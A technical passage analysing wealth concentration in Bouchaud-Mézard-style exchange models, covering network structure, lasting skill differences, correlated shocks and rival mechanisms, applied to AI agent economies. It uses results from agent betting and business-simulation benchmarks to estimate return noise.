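|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2 |

In simulations of 5,000 agents, the exponents differed from the theory by less than about 0.1. Ichinomiya's equation predicts that condensation begins at a J/σ² of 0.46 with four partners and 0.30 with ten. Bouchaud and Mézard found a lower threshold, 0.3, for four partners. Some agents in their graph had more partners than others, and Ichinomiya's equation is approximate, so neither figure gives the exact threshold.

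Bouchaud and Mézard hoped that a sparse network would allow a more realistic spending rate than the 1% a year that gives μ = 2 in the mean-field case. With the same random returns and four partners, the rate rises only to between 1.3% and 1.5%.

Below μ = 1, the power law breaks down among the richest agents, because no agent can own more than the total. In Ichinomiya's simulation with 50 partners and J/σ² = 0.05, the tail bent downwards at the top ranks, and he estimated the exponent from agents ranked 100th and lower. A study that fitted only the largest holdings in a condensed population would overestimate μ.

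### Does the distribution settle?

Medo doubted that wealth on sparse networks follows a lasting power law. The correlations he found between agents' fortunes in finite populations arise sooner on a network, first between neighbours, then between neighbours of neighbours. He estimated that a power law either never appears or lasts only about z/J, where z is the average number of partners. He suggested that Bouchaud and Mézard found power-law tails with four partners per agent because their simulations were too short and too small.

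Ichinomiya's later simulations count against this suggestion. One of them, with four partners per agent and J/σ² = 0.8, ran for 1,600/J, about 400 times Medo's limit, and still showed a clear power law. Ichinomiya measured each agent's wealth relative to the current average, whereas Medo's calculation used absolute units.

The same distinction explains why Liu and Serota could argue in 2017 that the model has no steady state. They showed that average wealth in a finite mean-field population follows a lognormal distribution that widens with time. When μ is above 2, the variance of its logarithm after time t is 2σ²t(μ − 1)/((μ − 2)N). For 100 agents with μ = 3 and σ² = 0.01 per year, the average typically drifts by about 20% in a century. The distribution of relative wealth keeps its shape as the average drifts. Liu and Serota report similar numerical results for partly connected networks,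 where relative wealth follows a generalised inverse gamma distribution, but they had no derivation for that case.

Still, the correlations Medo described matter more on a sparse network. Dividing by the population average removes only the movements that all agents share, so relative wealth still reflects movements shared within a neighbourhood. In a simulation with ten partners and J/σ² = 3, Ichinomiya found a correlation of 0.24 between an agent's wealth and the average wealth of its partners. A sample of AI agents that all trade with one another could therefore look richer or poorer, and more equal, than the population.

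### Wealth from position alone

So far, luck has decided which agents become rich, but on an uneven network an agent's position can decide it, even without random returns. Suppose ten agents start with $100 each and spend 10% of their wealth every month. Nine of them buy only from the tenth, the hub, which divides its own spending equally among the nine. In the first month the hub spends $10 and receives $90, so it ends with $180. Its wealth keeps growing until it owns as much as the other nine combined, because its spending then equals its income. At that point the hub has $500 and the others have about $56 each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4.

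Medo gives the general rule that an agent's expected wealth is proportional to its number of partners if all agents spend the same share of their wealth and divide it equally among their partners. If the number of partners follows a power law, wealth therefore does too, even when returns are not random.

The advantage depends on how agents spend. In Bouchaud and Mézard's simulation, every agent sends each partner the same share of its wealth, so an agent with nine partners spends nine times as large a share as an agent with one. Under that rule, the hub in the example would gain nothing. Burda and colleagues reject the rule for uneven networks because it would make rich agents avoid having many partners.

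Mobility can help distinguish the two causes. In the mean-field case, the rich and the poor change places over time. When Burda and colleagues simulated a fixed network whose agents had very different numbers of partners, no agent was the poorest at one time and the richest at another. *Persistence of wealth inequality from network effects* (Naggi, Rossini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a model that adds wages and consumption to trade like that in the Bouchaud-Mézard model. On hierarchical networks, weakly connected agents stayed at the bottom and lived on wages alone, while well-connected agents accumulated wealth through investment. The model matched real data better on these networks than on networks where every agent had the same number of partners.

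Lopsided trade has a similar effect to an uneven network. Suppose five agents trade in a line, and each spends 2% of its wealth on the next agent's products and 1% on the previous agent's. Trade between two neighbours balances when the later one is twice as rich. Wealth along the line is therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16, and the last agent holds 52% of the total.

Bouchaud and Mézard describe such biased flows by giving each agent a quantity U_i, which is like height in a landscape. Without random returns, each agent's wealth settles in proportion to e^(−U_i), so wealth collects in the deepest valleys. If the valleys' depths follow an exponential distribution, wealth follows a power law. In the extreme case, an agent that sells to others and never buys, such as a model provider that AI agents pay, ends up with all the wealth if there are no random returns.

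This description fails when the bias runs in a circle, for example when A buys mostly from B, B from C and C from A. In 2000, Bouchaud and Mézard wrote that little was known about the general case, with random returns or circular flows.

### Dense cores and sparse edges

In many countries, wealth follows a lognormal distribution among most people and a power law among the rich. *Effects of network topology on wealth distributions* (Garlaschelli and Loffredo, 2007) examines which networks reproduce this mixture in the Bouchaud-Mézard model. On random graphs, and on networks where a few agents have very many links, wealth was lognormal when links were rare and followed a power law when they were common. Giving some agents more links than others was not enough to produce both shapes at once.

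When one part of the network was dense and the rest sparse, the wealth distribution was a clear mixture of a power law and a lognormal. In the simplest example, M of the N agents all trade with one another and the others don't trade at all, and the overall distribution is a weighted sum of the two. An "octopus" network, with a randomly linked core and many agents attached to it by a single link, gave a similar distribution that looked much like real data.

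In these results, agents with fewer partners also trade less, so the two effects are mixed. Garlaschelli and Loffredo let each link carry a share J/N of wealth, where N is the number of agents. In a population of 5,000, an agent with four partners therefore spends less than a thousandth of J, and its wealth is close to the lognormal it would have without trade. The same rule makes μ in the dense core depend on the core's size. With J = σ², as in their simulation, μ should be 1.5 for a core of half the agents and 1.06 for a core of one-sixteenth. The lognormal part also keeps widening if its agents never trade, so the mixture depends on when it is measured. Payment data that pool busy AI agents with many idle ones could show the same two shapes.

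### Partners that follow wealth

Agents may also choose partners based on wealth. In the adaptive model of Burda and colleagues, the chance that two agents form a link rises with the product of their wealth, and existing links break at a constant rate. Each agent spends a fixed share of its wealth, split equally among its current partners.

Without further rules, the network collapses once μ is below 1. Poor agents rarely form new links, so they lose partners and the income from trading with them, which makes them poorer still. Nearly all agents end up isolated, and a tiny minority owns all the wealth.

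A small minimum support prevents the collapse. Burda and colleagues raised any agent that fell below 1% of average wealth back to that level, then rescaled all holdings to keep the total constant, which works like a proportional tax on everyone. Wealth and the number of links per agent both settled into power-law distributions. The richest agents still held a finite share of the wealth, but none held a finite share of the links.

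The changing links had little effect on the wealth distribution. At J/σ² = 0.01, the support raised μ from about 0.45 to 0.69 on fixed networks, and μ was between 0.64 and 0.75 with changing links. Condensation began at the same J/σ² on both kinds of network. But the changing links restored mobility, so agents' places in the wealth ranking were no longer stable, as they had been on fixed, uneven networks.

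Concentration and the number of links moved in opposite directions over time. Burda and colleagues read this as a sign that more trading links reduce inequality. But concentration could also reduce the number of links, because in their model it leaves most pairs of agents too poor to form them.

### When trade itself is the gamble

In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, investment returns are random, and trade spreads the gains and losses among agents. In yard-sale models, trade itself is the source of luck. Two agents stake a fraction of the poorer one's wealth, and chance decides who wins it. Having fewer trading partners limits concentration in these models, because an agent can win only from those it trades with.

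In *Scaling in local to global condensation of wealth on sparse networks* (2023), each locally rich agent took nearly everything its k partners had, which left it with about k + 1 times the average wealth. Inequality stopped growing for a while, then rose again. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) shows that a sparse network can sustain many rich agents as long as no two of them trade with each other, whereas only one can stay rich when everyone trades with everyone. Sparse trade among AI agents would therefore increase concentration if their random gains come from outside the network, but could limit it if they win those gains from one another.

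## Lasting advantages, shared shocks and rival explanations

In the Bouchaud-Mézard model every agent has the same mean return, so only luck and position in the trading network can make one richer than another. Real AI agents run on different models with different tools, so some may earn more than others for as long as they operate. Bernard and colleagues studied the mean-field case, in which everyone trades with everyone, and gave each agent its own mean return m_i. They found that a lasting advantage can produce condensation, which luck alone never does in a large mean-field population.

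### One better agent

Suppose for now that returns don't fluctuate. All fortunes end up growing at a common rate γ, because every agent receives income from the same pool. The mean-field equation then reads γW_i = m_i W_i + J(W̄ − W_i), which gives

W_i/W̄ = J/(γ + J − m_i)

The growth rate γ takes the value at which these ratios average to one.

If 1,000 agents each spend 1% of their wealth a month, and one earns 3% a month while the others earn nothing, the leader's wealth grows by about 2% a month after spending. The others live on what the leader spends, so their wealth eventually grows at the same rate. By the formula, each has 0.01/(0.02 + 0.01), or a third, of average wealth. Together they hold a third of the total, and the leader holds two-thirds.

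Physicists call this localisation, because a finite share of the wealth stays with one particular agent. Bernard and colleagues show that the leader's share is 1 − J/J_c, where J_c is the trade rate at which localisation ends. (They write φ and φ_c for J and J_c.) In the example, J_c equals the leader's advantage, 3% a month. If all agents spent 4% a month, the better agent would end up with only four times the average, or 0.4% of the total.

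When many agents have different returns, J_c is the harmonic mean of the gaps between the best return and the others. Small gaps count most in a harmonic mean, so close rivals make it harder for one agent to dominate. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 3% a month, J_c is zero, and even a little trade prevents localisation. If the density of agents instead falls linearly with return, reaching zero at 3%, J_c is 1.5% a month.

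Copies of the best model have no lasting advantage over one another. Suppose 1% of the agents are copies of a model that earns 3% a month, and the rest earn nothing. At J = 1%, the copies together hold 67% of the wealth, but each copy's share shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Counting by wallet would therefore show many moderately rich agents, but if one company ran all the copies, counting by operator would show extreme concentration.

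Trade limits this concentration but also slows growth. Without noise, the growth rate γ equals the wealth-weighted average of the agents' returns, so the economy grows fastest when the agent with the highest return owns most of the wealth. In the example with a single leader, growth is 2% a month when agents spend 1%, and close to zero when they spend 3% or more. A platform that earned a percentage of all wealth would therefore have a reason to keep redistribution low.

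Localisation also takes time. From an equal start, the leader gains about 2% a month on the others and needs roughly ln(1,000)/0.02, or 350 months, to acquire a large share of the total. A 50-round experiment with the same rates per round would end long before that.

### Skill and luck together

Random returns weaken the leader's position. As they compound, they add σ² to the growth rate of a large group's total wealth, but the leader, as a single agent, doesn't get this increase.

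The effect is easiest to see in the tail exponents. As long as no agent holds a finite share, each agent's relative wealth follows its own inverse gamma distribution, with exponent

μ_i = 1 + (γ + J − m_i)/σ²

Here γ and m_i are growth rates of expected wealth. An agent whose return equals the economy's growth rate has the usual tail exponent, 1 + J/σ². Agents with higher returns have smaller exponents and so heavier tails. If J and σ² are both 1% a year, the exponent is 2 for an agent growing at the economy's rate and 1 for an agent whose return is one percentage point higher. When the return is two points higher, the exponent reaches zero and the agent holds a finite share of total wealth.

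Bernard and colleagues mainly consider normally distributed mean returns. The best of 10,000 agents then has a mean return about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Σ₀ denotes this gap. They find three phases in a large population. Their σ² is twice Bouchaud and Mézard's σ², which the table uses.

| Phase | Conditions | Who holds the wealth |
|---|---|---|
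| Delocalised | J above the limits in the other two rows | No agent holds a finite share |
| Localised | σ² below Σ₀/2 and J below Σ₀ − σ² | One of the few best agents holds a finite share |
| Partially localised | σ² above Σ₀/2 and J below Σ₀²/(4σ²) | A few agents hold a finite share, and they keep changing |

The paper's text gives the condition for the partially localised phase as σ > Σ₀², almost certainly a misprint for σ² > Σ₀. In the paper's notation, the largest share has a tail exponent of 1 − Σ₀²/σ⁴, which is positive only if σ² > Σ₀. The paper's conclusion also gives this condition, and its units agree, since both sides are rates per unit of time. In Bouchaud and Mézard's notation it becomes σ² > Σ₀/2. The limits on J in the last two rows then meet at J = Σ₀/2, as they should.

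Bernard's doctoral thesis, *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics*, later corrected the boundary between the two condensed phases. The earlier calculation left out random movements in average wealth, which matter once a few agents hold much of the total. The partially localised phase therefore extends to weaker noise. Under the corrected condition, this boundary is at σ² = Σ₀/4 when trade is very rare. The limits of the delocalised phase don't change.

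Small differences in skill are enough for condensation. With σ² and J both at 1% a year, identical agents would have μ = 2 and no condensation. Condensation begins once the best agent leads the average by two percentage points a year. Among 10,000 agents, that lead corresponds to a standard deviation in mean returns of about half a percentage point. This figure is rough because finite-population corrections shrink only as 1/ln N.

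The two condensed phases differ most in who leads. In the localised phase, a rival with an ordinary fortune needs a time proportional to ln N to catch up, so the lead rarely changes hands and only the few best agents ever take it. In the partially localised phase, roughly N^μ agents compete for the lead, where μ = 1 − Σ₀²/(4σ⁴). If σ² equals Σ₀, μ is 0.75 and about 1,000 of 10,000 agents compete. Their advantage over the average agent is about half the best agent's. An average agent would almost never lead, so frequent changes at the top don't prove that skill is irrelevant.

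Two changes to the assumptions remove the lasting leader. The first is to give mean returns a firm upper limit instead of a bell curve. Many agents then have mean returns close to the limit, and random variation in returns keeps any one of them from staying ahead, according to the thesis. The second is to reset every agent to a small starting balance at random times. No single agent is then likely to last long enough to dominate a large population, although a changing group of agents still can.

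The evidence for all this comes from calculations and simulations in which every agent trades equally with every other. The simulations confirmed the localised phase and the predicted tail exponent in the partially localised phase. There is still no exact formula for the growth rate in the partially localised phase.

### Shocks that agents share

Copies of one model may make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose the returns of any two agents have correlation ρ. Each return then consists of a common part c(t) with strength ρσ², which changes everyone's wealth by the same percentage, and an individual part η_i(t) with strength (1 − ρ)σ²:

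dW_i/dt = [c(t) + η_i(t)] W_i + J(W̄ − W_i)

Let C(t) be the factor by which the common part alone would have multiplied wealth since the start, and write W_i = C V_i. The left side becomes C dV_i/dt + c C V_i. The second term cancels the common return on the right, and dividing by C leaves

dV_i/dt = η_i(t) V_i + J(V̄ − V_i)

This is the original equation with weaker noise. Relative wealth W_i/W̄ equals V_i/V̄, so its tail exponent is

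μ = 1 + J/((1 − ρ)σ²)

*Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* uses the same substitution to remove a constant return that all agents share. The substitution works equally well when the shared return fluctuates.

Agents whose errors are correlated therefore have more equal wealth. If J = σ², independent agents have μ = 2 and a Gini coefficient of 0.50. A correlation of 0.5 raises μ to 3 and lowers the Gini to 0.375. At a correlation of 0.9, μ is 11 and the Gini is 0.18. An experiment with copies of one model could find little inequality for this reason alone, even if every agent's balance swings widely.

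But the agents are not safer, because the shared part of their shocks doesn't average out, no matter how many agents there are. With σ² = 0.01 per year and ρ = 0.9, average wealth typically rises or falls by about 13% in a year.

A researcher who estimates σ² from fluctuations in single balances would predict too heavy a tail. Taking the difference between two agents' returns removes the shocks they share. The variance of this difference per unit of time is 4(1 − ρ)σ², and a quarter of that, (1 − ρ)σ², is the noise strength to use in the formula for μ.

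The common part of a shock cancels only if it changes every agent's wealth by the same percentage. If one agent puts all its money into a trade and another puts in half, a shared mistake about that trade costs the first agent twice as large a percentage, which changes their relative wealth. The cancellation also fails if there are many model families and only members of the same family err together, because a shock to one family changes its wealth relative to the others. With many families, the whole population keeps the exponent 1 + J/σ², although wealth is more similar within each family.

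### Exchange of a fixed total

Other mechanisms can produce inequality without random returns on wealth. In the simplest, randomly chosen pairs of agents repeatedly pool their money and divide it at random. Total money stays constant, and the distribution becomes exponential. It has no heavy tail, but its Gini coefficient is the same as the Bouchaud-Mézard model's at μ = 2.

Banerjee (2025), in *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction*, extended the rule to groups of up to six. In simulations of 100 agents, inequality fell steadily as the groups grew. For groups of three, the wealth distribution had the same shape with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. The rules for dividing the pot explain the decline in inequality better than the number of participants, which is Banerjee's explanation. These rules cap one agent's share at two-thirds of the pot in a group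 of three and one-third in a group of six. If every possible division of the pot were equally likely, the distribution would stay exponential for groups of any size.

Wealth can also follow a power law when its total is fixed, if exchange favours the rich. *Universal power law and condensation of wealth or population* (Igoshin, Makarov and Morozov, 2026) studies a game in which two random agents meet and one unit of money passes between them, more often to the richer one. As average wealth rises, the distribution approaches a density proportional to m^(−2), where m is an agent's wealth, which corresponds to a tail exponent μ of 1. The strength of the bias doesn't affect this value, whereas in the Bouchaud-Mézard model μ varies with trade and noise.

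A finite population can hold only about κ ln(κN) units of money per agent in this form, where N is the number of agents and κ depends on the bias. If the richer agent receives the unit 75% of the time, κ is 0.5, and 300 agents can hold about 2.5 units each. Any excess ends up with a single agent. When Igoshin and colleagues raised the average from 6 units per agent to 12, the richest agent received 99.6% of the added money.

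The leader stops gaining when two-thirds of the others have nothing. It wins three out of four meetings with agents that have money, but only a third of the others have any, so it gains a unit in a quarter of all meetings. It also loses a unit in a quarter of all meetings. No agent has a lasting advantage, and the leader can change. Because the limit grows with ln N, a larger population with the same average wealth might have no such leader. At an average of 5 units, the formula predicts this above roughly 44,000 agents.

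In yard-sale trading, the stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. An agent that wins 20% of its wealth and then loses 20% is left with 96%, so the poor tend to get poorer even though each bet is fair. Without redistribution, one agent eventually owns everything. Redistribution at any constant rate prevents this, unless the richer agent also has better odds.

In *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution*, Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025) examined the version of the model that gives the richer agent better odds. When everyone can trade with everyone, a single leader emerges if the redistribution rate χ is below ζ, the strength of the richer agent's edge. The leader holds a share of about 1 − χ/ζ. The distribution has a light tail when χ is above ζ and a heavy tail only when the two are equal.

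In the yard-sale model, the leader's share has the same form as 1 − J/J_c in the model with lasting advantages, so we can't tell from its size alone which mechanism produced it. The yard-sale leader is no better than anyone else, but its early luck gave it better odds later.

### Popular sellers and bold bettors

Preferential attachment concerns whom agents pay. Suppose each new payment goes to a new seller with probability α. Otherwise it goes to an existing seller, with a chance proportional to the number of payments that seller has already received. After t payments, a seller with k of them gains new ones at an average rate of (1 − α)k/t per payment. A seller that arrived at payment number s therefore has about (t/s)^(1−α). New sellers arrive evenly over time, so the number of payments per seller has a power-law tail with

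μ = 1/(1 − α)

μ is 1.11 if 10% of payments go to new sellers and 2 if half do. As Igoshin and colleagues point out, models of this kind have no universal exponent. The process requires neither random returns nor a link between spending and wealth. It also makes the oldest sellers the largest, which isn't true of the Bouchaud-Mézard model once the wealth distribution has settled. Experiments on AI agents have looked for preferential attachment directly.

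Disagreement can also create heavy tails. Suppose an agent gives an event a 60% chance when the market price implies 50%. If it bets 60% of its wealth on the event and 40% against it, its wealth grows by 20% if the event happens and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't. Gains and losses are proportional to wealth, as in the Bouchaud-Mézard model, but here they come from bets against other agents.

Bouchaud and Farmer analyse such a market in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020). The agents' average belief influences whether the event happens. Agents learn from outcomes but gradually forget old ones, and newcomers with random beliefs occasionally replace them. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, explains that the agents therefore never stop disagreeing or betting. Agents who win bold bets become extremely rich for a while, and wealth follows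 a power law.

Bouchaud and Farmer reported a Gini of 0.7, a median wealth of 39% of the average, a top 1% threshold of 8.9 times the average, and a tail exponent near 1.4. The Bouchaud-Mézard model with μ = 1.4 gives almost the same results, with a Gini of 0.68, a median of 37% and a threshold of 9.0. Matching all four statistics would not have shown which mechanism was responsible.

A later comment with nearly the same title, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), disputes Bouchaud and Farmer's figures. It distinguishes the distribution of wealth at one moment from the distribution of each family line's average wealth over time, which evens out in the long run. It finds that median wealth at one moment is only about 0.52% of the average, which would make the betting market far more unequal than Bouchaud and Farmer reported. The Bouchaud-Mézard model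 would need a μ of about 1.004 to match that median.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Changing the amount of trade is a stronger test than fitting one distribution, because rival models predict different effects. In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, agents that spend a larger share of their wealth on one another become more equal. In yard-sale trading, more frequent trades increase concentration unless redistribution keeps pace. When agents pool and divide a fixed total at random, more frequent trades produce the same distribution sooner.

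Following the same agents over time can separate luck from lasting advantage. If the agents are identical, each one's relative wealth averages 1 over a long enough period. If they differ permanently, their averages settle at different levels. Researchers can also restart an experiment with equal funds, which is easy with AI agents and impossible with households. If the same agent wins every time, it probably has an advantage in ability or position. If the winner changes, the cause is more likely to be luck, or an early lead that later trades reinforced.

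Condensation is hard to recognise because the largest value drawn from an ordinary power law often stands far above the rest. Igoshin and colleagues met this problem with city populations in 53 countries. On average, the largest city lay well above the trend set by the others, but random samples from an ordinary power law showed at least as large an excess in 82% of simulations. A better test compares the gap between the largest and second-largest values with the gaps further down. By that test, the largest city exceeded the typical power-law expectation in 36 of the 53 countries, when chance alone would give about half. The same test would suit wallet balances if the researcher first groups wallets by operator.

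The table lists the signs that would distinguish the mechanisms. The entries for lasting advantages assume normally distributed mean returns.

| Mechanism | Tail of the distribution | Turnover at the top | Effect of more exchange | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud-Mézard, identical agents | Power law, μ = 1 + J/σ² | Leaders fall back over the relaxation time | μ rises | Largest share shrinks as N^(−(μ−1)/μ) |
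| Lasting advantages, weak noise | One agent far above the rest | Rare, among the few best agents | Leader's share falls and finally vanishes | Preventing a leader takes more trade |
| Lasting advantages, strong noise | Largest share has μ below 1 | Frequent, among many good agents | Condensation ends at J = Σ₀²/(4σ²) | Preventing condensation takes more trade |
| Random division of a fixed total | Exponential | Frequent | Same distribution, reached sooner | None |
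| Yard-sale trading with an edge for the rich | Light, or one agent far above the rest | Rare, and the leader is no better than others | Concentration rises unless redistribution does too | Still one leader, or more local leaders on a network |
| One-unit exchange that favours the rich | μ = 1 near the limit, with any excess held by one agent | Possible, since no agent has a lasting advantage | Same distribution, reached sooner | Limit per agent rises with ln N, so the leader may disappear |
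| Preferential attachment | Power law in payments received, μ = 1/(1 − α) | Rare, and early arrivals stay ahead | μ changes only with the share going to new sellers | Largest share shrinks as N^(−α) |
| Disagreement among bettors | Power law | Winners of bold bets are rich for a while | Betting is the source of the inequality | Not established |

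## Experiments on how agents gain, lose and spend

Betting markets and simulated businesses show how AI agents' wealth grows and how much it comes to differ between copies of the same model. A simulated town shows how fast agents pass money on. None of these experiments combines random returns and exchange in the form the Bouchaud-Mézard equation requires.

### Betting on what they know

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran small betting markets among copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. In each round, three random bits select one of eight possible outcomes, and each of three agents receives a signal about one bit. The agents divide their wealth among the outcomes. All stakes go into one pool, and the agents who backed the actual outcome share the pool in proportion to their stakes on that outcome.

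In one market, all three agents observed the same bit through separate sensors, with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the pool in all five runs.

Betting theory predicts this. Suppose the agent with the 10% error rate puts 90% of its wealth on the outcomes consistent with its reading and 10% on the others. Each round multiplies the ratio of its wealth to the best-informed agent's by 0.9 if the reading is right and by 0.1 if it is wrong. The natural logarithm of this ratio falls by 0.325 per round on average, so a thousandfold gap opens in about 21 rounds. The odds don't affect the ratio, because they scale both agents' winnings equally.

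Qian also asked agents for their probabilities and calculated what bets based on those probabilities would earn. Differences in growth matched differences in information to within 0.046 per round, in settings where each agent's information was worth between 0.37 and 1.39.

This market corresponds to the model with lasting differences in returns and no exchange (J = 0). Nothing spreads the winnings, so an agent with any lasting advantage eventually ends up with everything. The result therefore doesn't show what luck alone would do among identical agents.

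### Clones and ruin

In another of Qian's markets, the agents were closer to identical. Two clones saw the same bit and a third agent saw a different one, so all three were equally well informed. If each had spread its wealth evenly over the four outcomes its signal allowed, no wealth would have changed hands in any round.

Qian predicted before the experiment that the clones would finish within 10% of each other. In two of the five runs, they finished exactly equal. In two others, the gap between them was 1.0 and 0.5 times their average wealth. The fifth run had no valid score because nobody bet on the actual outcome in one round.

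Qian attributes the gaps to ruin, since the agents often bet everything on the outcome they thought most likely, and one stray bet could eliminate a clone for good. However, the paper's data don't show a clone at zero. The clones finished with 75% and 25% in one unequal run, and with 37.5% and 62.5% in the other. These simple fractions still suggest a few very large bets, because many small gains and losses would be unlikely to produce them and would almost never leave two agents exactly equal after 40 rounds. The clones' shares also add up to 100% in every scored run, so the third agent may have lost everything, unless the paper counted only the clones.

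The random returns in the Bouchaud-Mézard model are percentages that accumulate gradually, and they can make an agent very poor but never ruin it completely. An agent that loses an all-in bet is left with nothing, and in a market without exchange it stays at zero because it cannot bet again. No value of σ² describes such a loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

With exchange, a ruined agent can start again on income from others, and ruin can then create a power law of its own. Suppose each agent loses everything with probability q per round, and the survivors gain just enough to keep expected wealth constant. If agents spend a share Jτ of their wealth per round, and q is larger than Jτ, the round-by-round version of the model gives roughly

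μ = q/(q − Jτ)

With a 5% chance of ruin and 1% spending per round, μ is about 1.25. If the agents spend 5% or more, no power-law tail forms.

Ruin is also common in longer experiments. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five models bet on a past season of English Premier League football, with five runs per model. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money left. In one run, Kimi K2.5 accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

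*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, each running an online store for a simulated year in five separate runs that started with ¥100,000. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt. Two of the GPT-5.5 runs did so on day 17, before receiving any sales revenue. The five GPT-5.5 runs averaged ¥702,000, so if the two bankrupt ones ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million. Early bankruptcy accounts for much of the difference between these identical agents.

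### Do stakes grow with wealth?

An agent that follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising long-run growth, keeps its gains and losses proportional to its wealth, as the Bouchaud-Mézard power law requires. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r per unit staked, the Kelly stake is a fraction (rp − (1 − p))/r of the agent's wealth. At even odds (r = 1) and a 55% chance of winning, the agent stakes 10% of its wealth.

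Grady and colleagues scored agents on the growth of the logarithm of their money, which the Kelly criterion maximises. Nearly every model discussed the criterion, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent had no principled rule for the size of its stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it. Copies of GPT-5.4 mostly staked between 4% and 8% of their money, which makes gains and losses proportional to wealth. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro instead staked in ways that make gains and losses similar in size whether an agent is rich or poor. One bet a flat £10 each time from a starting balance of £220, and the other calculated its stakes from a fixed £200, however much it had.

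Copies of one model also took very different risks. The most profitable GPT-5.4 run staked 8% of its money per bet and finished 34% up. Another run concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers and placed one-penny bets on 60% of matchdays. Both runs had the same instructions and starting funds, but their return noise differed greatly. Copies of one model may not share a single σ², because each copy chooses its own strategy.

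Fixed overheads and limits on size also keep business returns from being proportional to capital. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent $80,000 to run a simulated trading company for 30 days. Each company pays $200 a day in overheads, or 7.5% of its starting capital over the 30 days. The same overheads would take only 3% from a company with $200,000, so richer agents have an advantage. Limits on size reduce this advantage. Fan and colleagues allow an agent at most four stores, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a year of running a single vending machine business.

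The simulated business affects whether wealth compounds. *CEO-Bench* (2026) compares two growth curves for Claude Fable 5. In the vending business, its average balance rose steadily from $500 to about $5,700. In its best run of a simulated software company, its balance fell from $1 million to $626,000 within 30 days, then compounded to $12.6 million. Only the software company's later growth resembles the multiplicative returns in the Bouchaud-Mézard model. A single best run also doesn't measure how much luck varies.

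Each of these benchmarks also reports results from one starting balance. Researchers could test whether a richer agent earns the same percentage as a poorer one by running the same model with, say, ten times the money.

### How far copies drift apart

Copies of a model can diverge even in a simulation without chance events, because a language model's output is partly random. *MANGO Arena* (2026) repeated a supply-chain simulation with identical prompts, seeds and settings, and measured the "bullwhip", the amount by which swings in demand grow on their way up the chain. For one model, the factory's bullwhip was 6.9 in one run and 113.4 in the repeat, although no software calls failed in either. Small differences in early orders had grown at each step of the chain.

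Repeated business runs allow a rough estimate of σ². In the Bouchaud-Mézard model without exchange, the variance of the logarithm of wealth among copies is 2σ²T after a time T. Most benchmarks publish only the mean and standard deviation of final wealth. If final wealth is lognormal, and c is the standard deviation divided by the mean, then

σ² = ln(1 + c²)/(2T)

Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times in the same simulated market. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of $168,867 and a standard deviation of $47,185, so c is 0.28 and σ² is about 3.8% per 30 days. The table compares three models that Fan and colleagues also tested in year-long runs. Neither paper calculates σ², so the values here are estimates from applying the formula above to their published figures. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the logarithm of final wealth.

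| Model | Spread after 30 days, Pan and colleagues | σ² per 30 days | Spread after a year, Fan and colleagues | σ² per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 3.8% | 0.22 | 0.19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.21 | 2.1% | 0.23 | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.38 | 7.1% | 0.44 | 0.80% |

None of these three models went bankrupt in the year-long runs. Models that did go bankrupt are unsuitable for the calculation because a few bankrupt copies would dominate the variance.

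Returns from betting have a similar spread. Grady and colleagues report returns of +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8% and −44.7% for four copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The average implies that the fifth returned about −19%. The spread is 0.29 over a season of about nine months, or a σ² of roughly 0.45% per 30 days.

Within each of these three benchmarks, all runs faced the same market or the same matches, so the differences between runs come from the individual noise that determines μ, not from shared shocks. *KiranaBench* (2026), which simulates a neighbourhood shop in India, can't isolate this noise because each run had a different simulated month. One model, Gemma 4, made Rs 37,226 in one run and lost Rs 40,762 in another, but that gap combines the agent's luck with differences in the market.

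The estimates are imprecise. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for a variance extends from about a third of the estimate to eight times it, and with ten runs, from about half to a little over three times. The agents also worked alone against scripted competitors. Copies of an agent in a shared market would compete for the same customers, so one copy's gain could be another's loss.

The table also gives a reason to doubt the model's form of noise. In the model, luck keeps accumulating, so the spread should grow with the square root of time. GPT-5.6 Sol's spread of 0.27 after a month would become 0.96 after a year, so copies would typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.6. In the year-long benchmark the factor was only 1.24. This doesn't refute the model, because the two benchmarks simulate different businesses, but the results would also fit a process in which early choices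 of products and suppliers account for most of the spread and later luck adds little. Monthly balances from the same runs would show which description is right.

Pan and colleagues attribute 65% of the variation in final wealth to the choice of model and 35% to differences between repeated runs of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's average final wealth was 1.8 times that of Claude Opus 4.8. If both could keep growing at these rates however wealthy they became, the wealth of a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent in a large population of Opus agents would grow by about 2% a day relative to theirs. Ignoring random returns, the formula for one better agent implies that all agents would have to spend about 2% of their wealth on one another every day to stop that agent from dominating.

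### Copies that choose alike

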